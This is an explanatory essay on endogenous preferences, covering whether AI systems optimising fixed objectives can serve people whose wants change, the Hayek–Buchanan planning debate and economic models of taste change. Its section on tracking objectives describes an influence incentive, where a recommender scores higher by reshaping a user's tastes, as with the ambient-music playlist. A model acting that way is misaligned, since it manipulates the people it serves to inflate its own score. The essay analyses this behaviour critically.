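# Endogenous preferences and AI systems that optimise fixed objectives

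## The argument and what it claims

In economics and decision theory, a preference is a person's ranking of options, such as tea over coffee or a quiet street over a short commute. Economists have mostly taken such rankings as given, studying how well markets or governments satisfy them and leaving their origin to other disciplines. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, has adopted much of this outlook. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the dominant practice as trying to match a system's behaviour to the preferences of its users or developers, usually by turning those preferences into a numerical score and training the system to maximise it.

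Critics in both fields argue that people's preferences form and change as they choose, watch one another and encounter new things, so a system that optimises a fixed objective cannot capture them. The economist James Buchanan made the original argument in 1982, in a dispute about markets. Recent writers apply it to AI. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* uses it against the hope that AI could run an economy, while Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, use it against the usual way of aligning chatbots and recommender systems, the software that selects and ranks what each user of a platform sees. A personal blog post, *What do we want AI to align to?* (2025), connects the two disputes and calls a fixed alignment target "doomed to fail, much like central economic planning".

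These writers mean different things by "fixed objective" and "capture". Each term has at least three senses, and the argument is much stronger on some of them than on others.

### Preferences, objectives and a year of music

Suppose a music service signs up a listener, Mira, in January. It plays her pairs of tracks and records which one she picks. From her picks it estimates a utility function, a rule that gives higher numbers to the options she ranks higher. Mira will not pick consistently, so engineers commonly assume that the chance of her picking a track is proportional to exp(β × utility), where β measures how reliably she picks what she likes better. If jazz is worth 8 to her, folk is worth 5 and β is 0.5, she picks jazz over folk with odds of e^1.5, or about 4.5 to 1. The service runs this calculation backwards to infer from how often she picks jazz how much more she likes it.

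An objective is the quantity that engineers build or train a system to maximise, and optimisation is the search for actions that maximise it. Mira's utility function is only a description of her until the engineers make it an objective by setting the service to find the playlists with the highest total utility over the year. Developers of language models do something similar when they train on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers in place of human judges, and the developers then train the language model further to produce answers that score highly.

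Now suppose Mira's tastes change. In January she rates jazz 8, folk 5 and ambient music 3. In the spring she makes friends who play folk, and from July she rates folk 9 and jazz 5. If she instead heard only ambient music for two months, which she would not have done on her own, she would grow so attached to it that she would rate it 10 for the rest of the year. Adding up one rating per month gives these totals.

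| Playlist for the year | Total by her January ratings | Total by her ratings at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Jazz throughout | 96 | 78 |
| Jazz to June, folk from July | 78 | 102 |
| Ambient throughout | 36 | 106 |

A preference is endogenous to a process that forms or changes it, and exogenous to a process if it exists beforehand and the process does not affect it. Mira's liking for folk is endogenous to her social life but exogenous to the music service, which had no part in it. If the service brings about her liking for ambient music, that liking is endogenous to the service. Bronk and Beckert (2022), in *The Instability of Preferences*, say that standard economics by default assumes preferences are exogenous, or "given". They quote the economist Kenneth Boulding's joke about the "Immaculate Conception of the Indifference Curve", the belief that tastes simply exist and that nobody can inquire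 into how they form.

They also object to defining a preference as whatever a person's choices reveal, because a preference defined that way cannot explain those choices. Mira may skip a jazz track because the phone rang. Her ranking helps explain what she plays over a year, but it is not the same thing as any single choice.

### Three readings of "fixed objective"

A snapshot objective takes its content from a person's preferences as somebody measured them at one time. The service that optimises Mira's January ratings plays jazz all year and books 96 points, although by her ratings at the time she gets only 78. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call this the "initial reward" objective and find it in one natural interpretation of reward modelling, in which developers first learn what a person wants and then optimise it.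 In work on AI for moral decisions, collecting people's judgments once is the standard approach, according to Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*

A tracking objective is a fixed rule whose content updates, such as "satisfy whatever Mira wants at each moment". The right-hand column of the table scores playlists by this rule. The service would score 102 points by following her from jazz to folk, but 106 by playing ambient music from the start, which would give her a taste for what she had ranked last. This is an influence incentive, meaning that the system scores higher by changing a person's preferences than by serving them. Carroll and colleagues call the rule "real-time reward" and match it to recommender systems that learn from clicks. They study the incentive with dynamic-reward models, in which the system's actions can alter the user's preferences.

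*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction. Some alignment methods adopt a static set of values, while personalised assistants target the user's currently inferred preferences. The paper classifies both as assuming stationarity, since neither accounts for how the user or society will change.

On the broadest reading, the argument covers any objective defined over features of options and outcomes that somebody listed before optimisation started. Suppose the service describes each track by genre, tempo, length and singer. In October a band releases songs that speed up and slow down with the listener's walking pace, and Mira loves them for that. No variable records this property, so however often the service revises the weights on its listed features, it can still give one of these songs the same score as an ordinary track with the same description.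 Cosmos Institute argues more generally that somebody has always decided what data to record and what to leave out, and that a system trained on the records inherits those decisions. The essay also raises the reply that large systems may learn features from experience that no designer specified. How far this reading reaches depends a good deal on whether such features count as "listed beforehand".

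### Three senses of "capture"

Capturing Mira's changing wants could mean predicting them, for example by forecasting in January that she will prefer folk by July. It could also mean representing them, which requires an objective that gives the right scores both before and after the change. Or it could mean serving her well while the change happens.

These are separate achievements. A service that forecasts the ambient path perfectly is in the best position to exploit it. An objective can include both her January and July ratings without settling which should count when they conflict. Keswani and colleagues raise this last problem for aligning a system with people whose moral preferences change, asking whether it should follow the earlier preference, the later one, their average, or something else.

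The computer scientist David Bau separates prediction from authority in *The Art of Wanting* (2026). He argues that however good AI becomes at predicting what people want, the right to decide what matters stays with people because they live with the consequences. His example is a houseplant, which grows towards the sun but has no say in urban planning. Andy Jones of the AI company Anthropic answered that he also saw himself as a plant growing towards the sun, and doubted that human wanting involves anything a language model must lack. Bau replied that the claim rests on having something to lose, not on a rich inner life. The two disagree about what makes a want count, and predicting human wants more accurately would not settle that disagreement.

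*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) develops the serving sense further. An AI delegate might faithfully carry out a person's stated objective while narrowing their capacity to revise it. According to the paper, satisfying a preference the system itself induced is not the same as the person flourishing. Its standard also includes whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, and can still change their ends. By that standard, the 106 points for a year of ambient music are not enough to judge how well the service treated Mira.

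### The argument in steps

With these distinctions in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. People form and revise many of their wants in the course of choosing, responding to other people and following trends.
2. Innovators keep adding options, and features of options, that nobody had listed.
3. A system that optimises a fixed objective needs its target, and the variables the target refers to, before it starts.
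4. Therefore some of what people come to want escapes any such system.

Kanwal and Tran state premise 1 more fully than anyone else in the alignment literature. They hold that preferences are layered, from momentary urges through practical goals and identity to abstract values, and that every layer changes over time. In their view, people construct preferences through interaction, including with the tools and surveys meant to measure them. The social part of the premise also appears in the debate about jobs in an AI economy. The essay *What will be scarce?* suggests that as people grow richer, they care more about the relationships, status and exclusivity attached to products, and connects this with René Girard's idea that people imitate one another's desires.

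Premise 1 is ambiguous, however. Perhaps Mira was always going to like folk once she heard enough of it, in which case she discovered a taste she already had. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a system could in principle pursue such a taste as a fixed but unknown target, namely what the person would want if better informed. They contrast this with genuine value change, in which a person drifts, deliberately cultivates a new taste or adapts to harsh circumstances, and the later preference is no better informed than the earlier one. The argument depends on genuine value change, and inconsistent answers alone don't establish it. Keswani and colleagues asked 404 people, over three to five sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the cases. On average, people changed their answer to the same case 6–20% of the time. Some had apparently moved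 to a simpler way of deciding, but other changes looked random and might have come from tiredness or inattention.

Premise 2 concerns the options themselves. Bronk and Beckert observe that the car created preferences for paved roads, motels, parking and touring in national parks, and eliminated demand for stables. Cosmos Institute's example is the Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979 although its own market research had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. According to the essay, no survey could have found the preference, because the product partly created it. Mira's move from jazz to folk, which illustrates premise 1, only reorders options the service could already describe. Under premise 2, the songs that follow her walking pace introduce a property it had no way to describe.

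Premise 3 is about optimisers rather than people, and it depends mainly on the word "beforehand". An engineer can fix in advance either the content of a target or only the rule that determines that content. The conclusion follows from the three premises only if we also assume that whatever the engineer fixed did not already provide for the change.

### Where the conclusion is strong and where it is weak

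The argument against a snapshot objective requires only that Mira's ranking changes, because a score built from her January ratings does not represent any later change. A sufficiently good model could forecast her July taste for folk to the week, and the service could still go on playing jazz because the objective does not reward switching. The harm depends on how fast preferences change relative to how long the objective stays in use. January ratings are a reasonable guide to the first week of February. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward-based methods for bounded tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, and criticise them only for assistants that act for a person across many contexts and over long periods.

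The claim about representation is much weaker against a tracking objective. The rule exists beforehand but its content doesn't have to, so premises 1 and 3 can both be true while the objective follows every change in Mira's tastes. Engineers can also define a utility function over whole histories, and such a function could give its highest score to "jazz to June, then folk". The statement that no fixed function can represent changing preferences is therefore false if taken literally. The remaining claim is about finding and using the right function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues show why that is hard with a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One function explains the purchases by a liking for apples. Another assigns a utility of one to that exact sequence; it fits the data equally well but doesn't help predict the next purchase.

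The argument still applies to tracking objectives in the serving sense, because of the influence incentive. Kanwal and Tran conclude only that alignment is not "solely" an optimisation problem over fixed objectives. The formal part of *Constructive Alignment* still sets the system a target, the person's true well-being over the whole interaction, which the system must estimate from imperfect evidence and pursue under constraints. They object to treating expressed preferences as the whole target, but they do not reject objectives as such.

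The reading about listed variables gives the broadest conclusion and requires the most of premise 2. The missing feature must matter to people, and no combination of the listed features can be able to stand in for it. Even then, the service can get around the problem by making Mira's own rating one of its variables. The rule "Play whatever she rates highly" mentions no property of the music, so it applies to the walking-pace songs as soon as she has heard and rated one. The remaining problem is prediction, because before that first rating the service has no grounds for choosing the new song over any other track of the same description, and even less for inventing it.

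The steps of the argument call for different kinds of evidence. Laboratory experiments can test whether choosing something, or learning that others like it, shifts people's preferences, and field studies can show whether such shifts last outside the laboratory. Measurements of deployed AI systems can help show whether those systems are among the causes. Premise 2 calls for research on innovation, especially on how often new products cannot be described in the terms available before they existed. Premise 3 calls for formal analysis and facts about how developers train their systems. Tests of how well models forecast what people will later want bear directly on the prediction sense of the conclusion. The serving sense depends partly on facts, such as whether the service caused Mira's new taste and whether she can still leave it behind, and partly on a judgment about which of her rankings should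 count.

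## The economists' case that wants cannot be known in advance

Economists reached this question through a dispute over central planning. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) traces the dispute to Ludwig von Mises, who argued in 1920 that factories and machines cannot have genuine prices unless they are privately owned, so a planner cannot allocate them efficiently. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board with enough information could set prices and production targets itself. Lange later called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" (quoted by Cosmos Institute) and suggested that a computer could solve the same equations in less than half a second. Hayek had already objected in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that nobody could supply the numbers for such equations, because the relevant facts are scattered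 among millions of people.

### Scattered wants and wants that do not exist yet

Hayek's examples all concern things that somebody already knows. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half-empty, and an estate agent knows about short-lived opportunities. Such facts disappear from statistics, which lump together items that differ in place and quality. Prices reflect these facts without anyone collecting them. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people all over the world use less of it without knowing why.

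People's wants are among these scattered facts. Hayek writes of "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know", which implies that the individuals do know. He says that if a planner could start from complete information and "a given system of preferences", the rest would be a matter of logic. He even finds it "just conceptually possible" that a single mind holding all the information could reach the solution that prices bring about.

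The dispersal claim is that wants exist but nobody can gather them in one place. Buchanan and some later writers make the formation claim, that some wants do not exist until people choose. A machine that copied the contents of every mind at midnight would solve the dispersal problem for a planner. But if the formation claim is true, the planner would still lack the wants that people would form during the next day's trading.

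Tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have but cannot put into words, is part of the problem of dispersed knowledge. Cosmos Institute describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong with a borrower but could not list the cues. It doubts that a model trained on video and audio could take over her judgment. Either way, she had the skill before she met the borrower, so the difficulty is getting that knowledge out of her head.

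### Buchanan's note

Buchanan's *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* responds to an essay by Norman Barry, who had written that market patterns "appear to be a product of some omniscient designing mind". Buchanan thought that defenders of markets who talked this way had conceded too much.

Some economists hold that a designer who knew everyone's utility function and constraints could decree the same allocation that the market produces. On that view, people come to the market with complete utility functions and merely apply them. Buchanan replies that nobody would then be making a genuine choice, and that the market's only advantage would be that the designer wouldn't have to collect the information.

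Buchanan denies that people have such functions. Once someone has made a series of decisions, an economist can write down a function that the decisions maximise, "as if" the person had been following it. But Buchanan says these functions are "generated in the choosing process". Suppose Mira, the listener from the previous section, takes £40 to a record fair and comes home with two folk albums and one of ambient music. An economist could easily find numbers afterwards that make this her best possible purchase, but Buchanan claims that nothing in Mira that morning corresponded to them. He argues that because people do not know what they will choose until they enter the process, it is "logically impossible" for an omniscient designer to know either, unless we rule out free will.

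The point about "as if" functions does not by itself support that conclusion. Rizzo (2013), in *James M. Buchanan*, observes that the standard theory of revealed preference also treats the utility function as something the economist constructs from choices, with no existence apart from them. An economist can hold that theory and still use past choices to predict the next one. Preferences that people construct on the spot can also be predictable. Rizzo describes a classic experiment in which people put a higher price on a long-shot bet than on a safer one, but take the safer bet when asked to choose between them. The method of asking seems to produce the ranking, yet the reversal is regular enough for an experimenter to expect it.

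Rizzo reads Buchanan as making a stronger claim, that people slowly change as they gain experience and invent what they want along the way, so that the choice itself is "only the final phase in preference creation". Rizzo contrasts this with the idealised person of economic theory, who has a ranking ready for every date and every state of the world. That person would have the utility function over whole histories described in the previous section. If Rizzo is right, nobody can find the correct utility function for Mira by examining her in January.

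### How many choices are creative?

Buchanan later narrowed the claim in work with Viktor Vanberg. *The Market as a Creative Process* (Buchanan and Vanberg, 1991) compared markets to the open-ended systems that the chemist Ilya Prigogine studied, which develop without heading for a set goal. *Constitutional Implications of Radical Subjectivism* (Buchanan and Vanberg, 2002) then distinguished creative choice from reactive choice. In the textbook model, preferences, resources and technology fix how much value an economy can produce, and the market produces all of it. People in that model only react, for example by planting different crops when rainfall changes. Creative choosers change the preferences, resources or technology. A planner with perfect knowledge of the present would still miss these changes, because "even perfect altruists who know everything must live and work in real time".

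The economist G. L. S. Shackle held that every choice creates a future that did not exist before. Buchanan and Vanberg think he may have generalised too readily. They say that many people mostly react to what creative choosers do, and that an observer can predict these people's choices, within limits, from the changes they face. Anyone may act creatively, but Buchanan and Vanberg don't estimate how often people do. This is a large concession for an argument about AI, because if most of what Mira buys in a year is reactive, a good forecaster can serve her well most of the time, and the formation claim applies only to the rest.

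Buchanan and Vanberg also conclude that if people's choices create value as they go, there is no scale independent of those choices for comparing a market with a plan. Different institutions would produce "incomparable patterns of results". Buchanan and Vanberg therefore compare institutions by their rules, such as whether people may freely enter and leave an occupation, rather than by the total value they produce.

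Hayek's later position lies between the dispersal claim and Buchanan's. Hayek (2002), in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a translation of a 1968 lecture, treats competition as a way of finding facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused, including "which things are goods". The word "discover" leaves open whether those facts existed beforehand. Hayek still accepted that an economy could produce more if all the knowledge that anyone had or could acquire were available in one computer. He objected that nobody knew how to achieve this, whereas Buchanan's objection would hold even if somebody did.

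Hayek also concedes in the lecture that where competition is worth having, nobody knows in advance what it should find, so nobody can measure how much of it competition did find. He instead compares societies that rely on competition with societies that do not, and considers the historical evidence clear. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) addresses this weakness, arguing that if the consequences of competition through innovation are inherently unpredictable, its benefits are ambiguous too. So even a complete proof that wants are unpredictable would not show that markets serve people well.

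Bronk and Beckert agree with the Austrian school, to which Hayek belonged, that preferences form in the market, but they disagree about who forms them. The Austrian school starts from the subjective judgments of individuals. Bronk and Beckert reply that individuals rely on shared means of judging goods, such as stories about the future and ways of classifying and rating quality. Sellers deliberately influence these. In the 1920s, Charles Kettering of General Motors called "the organized creation of dissatisfaction" the key to prosperity, and the company brought out new models every year so that owners would tire of the car they had.

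Buchanan sees the fact that wants form as people choose as a reason to respect their choices. That is harder to accept when a car company has planned the want. Kettering's method also depends on wants being somewhat predictable, since a firm would hardly retool its factories each year without some confidence that customers would become dissatisfied. Bronk and Beckert acknowledge that shared devices and stories partly coordinate how preferences change, which makes outcomes less contingent. They also think that people's values conflict and have no common scale, so a striking event or a social movement can suddenly shift a whole population's preferences. Their account suggests that socially formed wants are fairly predictable for long periods and then suddenly become unpredictable.

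### The Walkman as evidence

Cosmos Institute writes that Sony's own market research found no demand for the Walkman. But according to the business site Commoncog, Sony's co-founder Akio Morita wrote in his autobiography that he did not believe any amount of market research could have predicted the Walkman's success. That does not imply that Sony had research that found no demand.

Sound & Vision's *Flashback 1979* describes opposition from inside Sony. Colleagues told Morita that the company would have to sell 30,000 units for the product to make economic sense, but no Sony tape deck had ever sold more than 15,000. He said he would resign if the units failed to sell.

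The want also predated the product. According to *Walkman Story*, Sony's official account is that the other co-founder, Masaru Ibuka, asked for a modified version of the Pressman, a recorder Sony sold to reporters, so he could listen to music on flights. The article adds that other origin stories exist. Cosmos Institute itself mentions that Morita had noticed people taking large stereos to the beach. By Sony Insider's account, Morita told staff in February 1979 that the player would satisfy young people "who want to listen to music all day".

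So some people already wanted music on the move, and Morita inferred from this that the player would sell. But Sony sold only 3,000 units in the first month, according to *The first Sony Walkman goes on sale*, a History Channel article. Its representatives then approached pedestrians on the streets of Tokyo, and the first 30,000 units did sell out.

These facts fit two explanations equally well. People may have discovered that the player met a wish they already had, or the player may have given them a new taste for a private soundtrack in public places. Sales figures cannot show which happened. The episode is even weaker evidence that nobody can know wants in advance, because Morita's forecast was right and he based it on watching people. It does suggest that asking consumers about an unfamiliar product is a poor way to find out whether they will want it. But because it is a famous success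 picked out afterwards, it does not show how often such hunches fail.

### A model in which AI favours central control

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make the most developed case that AI undermines Hayek's argument. They model a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. Each party first decides how much effort to invest, for instance in getting to know a neighbourhood's tastes. The parties cannot write a contract that covers this effort, so how much each invests depends on what it expects to gain when they later divide the proceeds. Owning the café's assets improves a manager's bargaining position, because she could carry on alone if negotiations failed.

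Each party's share of the proceeds is its Shapley value, the average of what it adds over every order in which the parties could join. The three parties can join in six orders. A manager joins last in two of them and joins second, when only headquarters has joined, in one. In the other three she joins before headquarters and adds only what she can produce by herself, because the two managers can work together only through headquarters. These frequencies give the weights 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 below.

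Let *v* be the extra output when a manager who works with headquarters and has her own café's assets puts in a little more effort. The model adds a coordination multiplier λ, which is at least 1 and measures how much joint direction of both cafés raises *v*. It also adds local autonomy α, between 0 and 1, which is the share of *v* that she could achieve alone.

| Who owns the assets | A manager's gain from extra effort |
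|---|---|
| The managers | 1/3 of the extra output with everyone present + *v*/6 + α*v*/2 |
| Headquarters | 1/3 of the extra output with everyone present + λ*v*/6 |

The first term is the same in both rows, so central ownership motivates the manager more when λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α. For example, if a manager could achieve 20% of the extra output alone, joint direction has to raise the return on her effort by more than 60%. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the assets, so central ownership is more productive whenever λ > 1 + 3α. It could also be more productive at lower values of λ, if the gain at headquarters is large enough to outweigh weaker effort by the managers.

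AI enters through two channels, the first of which is the transfer of knowledge. If only a café's manager can hold the local knowledge that makes its assets useful, headquarters gains nothing by owning them, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig prove that the manager should own them, as Hayek would have expected. They argue that AI increasingly turns this knowledge into data that headquarters can acquire. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's sales systems may now identify that customer more reliably than the shopkeeper could. Once headquarters can acquire the knowledge, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies.

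The second channel is processing capacity. Suppose headquarters can handle only *K* of its *N* sites. The sufficient condition becomes λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)). With ten cafés and α at 0.2, λ must exceed about 2.5 if headquarters can handle five, but only about 1.24 if it can handle all ten. By increasing *K*, AI makes central control easier to justify.

This is a serious but contested answer to the dispersal claim. In his published comment on the chapter, the economist Avi Goldfarb points out that much tacit knowledge is held at headquarters, for example in marketing and supply chains, so AI could equally give it to a café owner, who would then not need the chain (Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*). AI may also spread quickly to everyone and give individuals abilities that only large organisations used to have. In a footnote he says he has "quibbles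 with the leap" from a model of the firm to conclusions about Hayek, command economies and socialism. His objections still concern who can obtain knowledge that already exists.

Neither text addresses the formation claim. In the model, neighbourhood tastes exist before a manager starts learning them, and nothing that she, headquarters or the customers do changes them. Ownership affects total output only through how much effort people invest. It cannot affect what customers come to value, so the model excludes the possibility that ten independent cafés would lead people to want different things than ten identical cafés would. When Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss the limits of their argument, they call preferences "a form of knowledge" that machines may never learn perfectly, especially when someone's tastes are unusual, but this still assumes that the preferences already exist to be learned.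 The parameters λ, α and *K* do not represent whether a preference has formed yet.

Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, takes up the formation claim and concludes that AI cannot make central planning viable. Following the economist Lynne Kiesling, he argues that some knowledge exists only in the context of a purposeful action, so no mechanism that works outside the market and ahead of it can reproduce that knowledge. He then classes AI as such a mechanism. That is true of a system that calculates an allocation in advance, but not of one that buys, sells and learns from the results. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention an experiment in which Anthropic let a language model make the key decisions for a small online shop. The shop lost money, but the model was taking part in a market and had access to whatever knowledge arises from trading. The formation claim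 is therefore an objection to replacing the process of choice, but not to AI systems that take part in it.

### Does the argument need free will?

Buchanan infers that the designer cannot know what people will choose because the choosers themselves do not know, and this does not follow. Mira may have no idea in the morning which albums she will buy, while her oldest friend could name them. Only the proviso about free will can justify this inference, and only on one view of free will. Compatibilists hold that people choose freely when they act on their own reasons, even if earlier events settled what they would do. A designer who knew those events could then work out a free choice ahead of time. Buchanan needs the rival view, which philosophers call libertarian (in a sense unrelated to politics), that nothing before a free choice settles it.

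He also has to assume a limited kind of omniscience, because a being who knew the future would know what people were going to choose, however free they were. Buchanan and Vanberg limit omniscience to perfect knowledge of the present. The conclusion follows from these two assumptions. But the first is the subject of one of the oldest disputes in philosophy, and the 1982 note contains no argument for it, so "logically impossible" is too strong.

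Even if both assumptions hold, a planner may lose little. Buchanan and Vanberg reject the idea that just any state of the world can follow the present one, so they accept that the past constrains what people do. If Mira's choice is open but people like her choose folk nine times out of ten, a designer who stocks folk will do well. The designer won't duplicate the market's results "precisely", as Buchanan puts it, but a planner might be content with an approximation.

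Buchanan and Vanberg also argue, without relying on any view about free will, that "we cannot know today what we shall know tomorrow". To predict next year's invention in full detail, somebody would have to invent it now. This is a good argument about new products, which a later section examines, but it does not apply to choices among familiar ones. It also does not rule out a capable designer inventing the product first.

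### Would an accurate simulation refute it?

Suppose the designer copies everyone at midnight and runs the copies through the next day's trading in an hour. If the copies are exact and nothing happens by chance, the designer knows by one in the morning what people will want by evening. This contradicts Buchanan's statement that a designer has "no means" of duplicating the results.

A defender of Buchanan can reply that the designer learned what Mira wants only by letting copies of her choose, so the process of choosing still took place. That is fair, and it preserves the idea that wants form in choosing. But it gives up the claim that matters to a planner, that nobody can know wants in advance. The reply also fails if a simple statistical model of past purchases forecasts Mira's shopping just as well, because then no copy of her has chosen anything. Only testing forecasts, not defining choice,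 can show how much of human choice is predictable in this way.

The simulation would have to include every chance conversation and every product that the copies invented, and the designer would first have to collect all the scattered knowledge that Hayek described. These are problems of resources and precision, which better technology reduces.

Buchanan could also say that even a perfect forecast is no substitute for voluntary exchange. *Hayek, Buchanan and the justification of the market* (Sugden 2024) shows how differently the two economists valued markets. Hayek valued the price system for making good use of divided knowledge, so a machine that did this better would be a real competitor. Buchanan wrote in 1964 that the market "is not a means toward the accomplishment of anything", only the form that voluntary exchange takes. A designer who correctly predicts that Mira would agree to a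 trade does not have her agreement. This objection holds however much AI improves, but it concerns who is entitled to decide, not whether wants can be known.

Acting on the forecast can also prevent the predicted want from forming. Suppose the simulated Mira spends an hour at a stall, talks to the owner and comes to love an album she had never heard of. The designer then cancels the fair and has the album delivered to the real Mira. Because she never had the conversation, the record may mean nothing to her. The simulation correctly showed what she would have wanted if the fair had gone ahead, but cancelling it removed the events that would have made her want the album. Cosmos Institute makes the same point about whole economies, arguing that a plan would destroy the system the planner had to model.

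The designer can respond by also simulating what people would want if they lived under the plan. Each possible plan then comes with its own set of wants. Mira might be content under several plans, as she would have been after a year of ambient music, so the designer would need a way to decide which version of her to satisfy.

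## Economic models in which preferences change

Before a designer could choose between the possible versions of Mira, someone would have to explain how each version comes about. Economists have developed several mathematical models of how preferences change. Each lets people's wants change in some way but holds something else constant, and what it holds constant largely determines whether the model can be used to rank the different people Mira might become.

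### Stable tastes and growing skill

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) make the most radical proposal, which is to treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people. Economists would then explain changes in behaviour by changes in incomes and prices, including implicit prices.

These hidden prices arise because Stigler and Becker treat a household as a small producer. In their model, Mira values concert tickets only because she can combine them with time and skill to produce what they call music appreciation. Her utility function is U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else she produces. This function stays the same all her life, while her "consumption capital", the skill she builds up through listening and education, grows.

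Suppose an hour of a listener's time is worth £12, and in January an hour of folk music gives her one unit of appreciation. By July, after months of listening, an hour gives her one and a half units. Each unit now costs her £8 instead of £12, so she consumes more. (The full formula also counts the skill each early hour builds for later ones as a benefit of that hour.) Stigler and Becker would describe this as a fall in price with no change in her tastes, although her friends would say she has come to like folk music.

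Harmful addictions work the other way round. Each dose of heroin reduces the capital that produces euphoria, so the user later needs more heroin to get the same euphoria. If this only slightly reduces the amount of euphoria she seeks, she takes more heroin while getting less euphoria. Stigler and Becker therefore predict that a tax on a harmfully addictive good should reduce addicts' use only slightly, whereas a tax on a beneficially addictive one should reduce it substantially.

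Stigler and Becker treat advertising as a hidden change in price. If an advertisement convinces buyers that a £10 product does 25% more for them, its price per unit of benefit falls to £8 and they buy more of it, though their tastes have not changed. Stigler and Becker allow that buyers may believe this "correctly or incorrectly". The model therefore records a price cut even when the advertisement is false, and anyone using it to measure welfare has to correct for the falsehood separately.

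Gene Callahan objected in Mises Daily in 2001 that Stigler and Becker "define changes in taste out of existence" by relabelling them as changes in consumption capital. The objection has some force because nobody observes consumption capital directly, so an economist can use it to explain any rise in listening to folk music. Stigler and Becker accept that they cannot prove their thesis and ask readers to judge it by its predictions. But those predictions depend on further assumptions about how capital grows with listening, age or schooling, and an economist who believed that tastes change could adopt the same assumptions.

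The model is an example of a fixed function that represents changing wants, but it does little to help find the right function for a particular person. Stigler and Becker say they would welcome an explanation of why "some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart".

### Habits that build on themselves

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, develop the idea into a full model of how habits grow and fade. Its central equation tracks a stock of past consumption, S:

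dS/dt = c − δS − h(D)

Here c is current consumption, δ is the rate at which the effects of past consumption fade, and D is what the person spends on changing the stock directly, for instance on treatment to break a habit. If D is zero and δ is 0.2 per week, someone who listens to ten hours of folk music a week builds up a stock of 50, at which point the weekly fading (0.2 × 50 = 10) equals the weekly listening.

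At each moment the person's utility is u(y, c, S), where y is consumption of everything else. She chooses the lifetime path of consumption that maximises total utility, discounted at rate σ. The stock S changes how much she enjoys another hour of folk, but the function u stays the same.

Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted if consuming more now leads her to consume more later. This happens when

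(σ + 2δ) × α<sub>cS</sub> > −α<sub>SS</sub>

α<sub>cS</sub> measures how much a larger stock adds to the value of a little more consumption. α<sub>SS</sub> is negative and measures how quickly each addition to the stock becomes worth less, or does more harm. Suppose α<sub>cS</sub> is 1, α<sub>SS</sub> is −0.5 and δ is 0.2. For a patient person with σ at 0.05, the left side is 0.45, which is less than 0.5, so she is not at risk. For an impatient person with σ at 0.15, the left side is 0.55, so she is at risk.

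When the effect is strong enough, the model has a tipping point. Somebody whose stock starts just above it consumes more and more, and somebody who starts just below it drifts towards giving up. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why many people smoke heavily and many not at all, while few smoke a little. It also helps explain why people tend to end strong addictions abruptly. (Economists have estimated the strength of such habits from field data, which a later section covers.)

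In simpler models of habit, people respond to their past consumption without foreseeing how today's consumption will change them. Becker and Murphy's "rational" consumers do foresee it, although their model also counts somebody who cares nothing for the future as rational. Stigler and Becker had already concluded that a heroin user who accurately foresaw the harm would be worse off if somebody stopped her from using the drug. This follows because a single utility function covers her whole life, so her earlier and later selves cannot disagree about what that life was worth. An engineer who knew this function could give an AI system a fixed objective that accounts for every change in her habits. But the model assumes away the question of which self the system should satisfy if they disagree.

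### Fashion and upbringing

Stigler and Becker argue that even fashion, which looks like the clearest case of tastes changing for no reason, reflects a constant taste for social distinction, and that only the goods that confer it change. They write a person's distinction as R = D + h, where D comes from the social environment and h from the person's own efforts. Since distinction is scarce, one person's gain lowers D for the others, who have to follow the new fashion to keep the distinction they had. The model implies that richer countries pay more attention to fashion than poorer ones, even with identical tastes.

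Edi Karni and David Schmeidler showed in 1990 that fixed preferences of this kind can produce endless cycles. Their model has two social groups and goods that differ only in colour. Everyone likes a colour more when members of the first group wear it and less when members of the second do. With three colours to choose from, each can go in and out of fashion indefinitely, although nobody's underlying preferences change.

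Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 1995 model of fashion adds a seller, a monopolist who pays a fixed cost to create each new clothing design. People wear the designs to signal that they are desirable company. The first buyers pay a high price, then the price falls and the design spreads. Eventually so many people own it that it no longer signals anything, and the monopolist profits by replacing it. Under some conditions, every consumer would be better off if nobody could use fashion.

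In Karni and Schmeidler's model the colours are interchangeable, and so are the designs in Pesendorfer's. A forecaster could therefore use these models to predict when a fashion will end, but not which one will follow, even if the models describe status-seeking correctly.

Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier (2001) let tastes themselves change, though only from one generation to the next. Parents try to pass on their own taste, and a child whose parents fail picks one up from an adult chosen at random. If q is the share of people with a taste for folk, and folk parents and other parents succeed with probabilities τ<sub>f</sub> and τ<sub>o</sub>, the next generation's share is

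q(next) = q + q(1 − q)(τ<sub>f</sub> − τ<sub>o</sub>)

Suppose 20% of adults prefer folk music. Folk parents pass on their taste half the time, other parents pass on theirs a tenth of the time, and the remaining children copy a randomly chosen adult. The share who prefer folk rises to 26.4% in the next generation. Parents in a majority make less effort to pass on their taste because they can rely on society to do it, while parents in a minority make more. As a result, both tastes can persist indefinitely.

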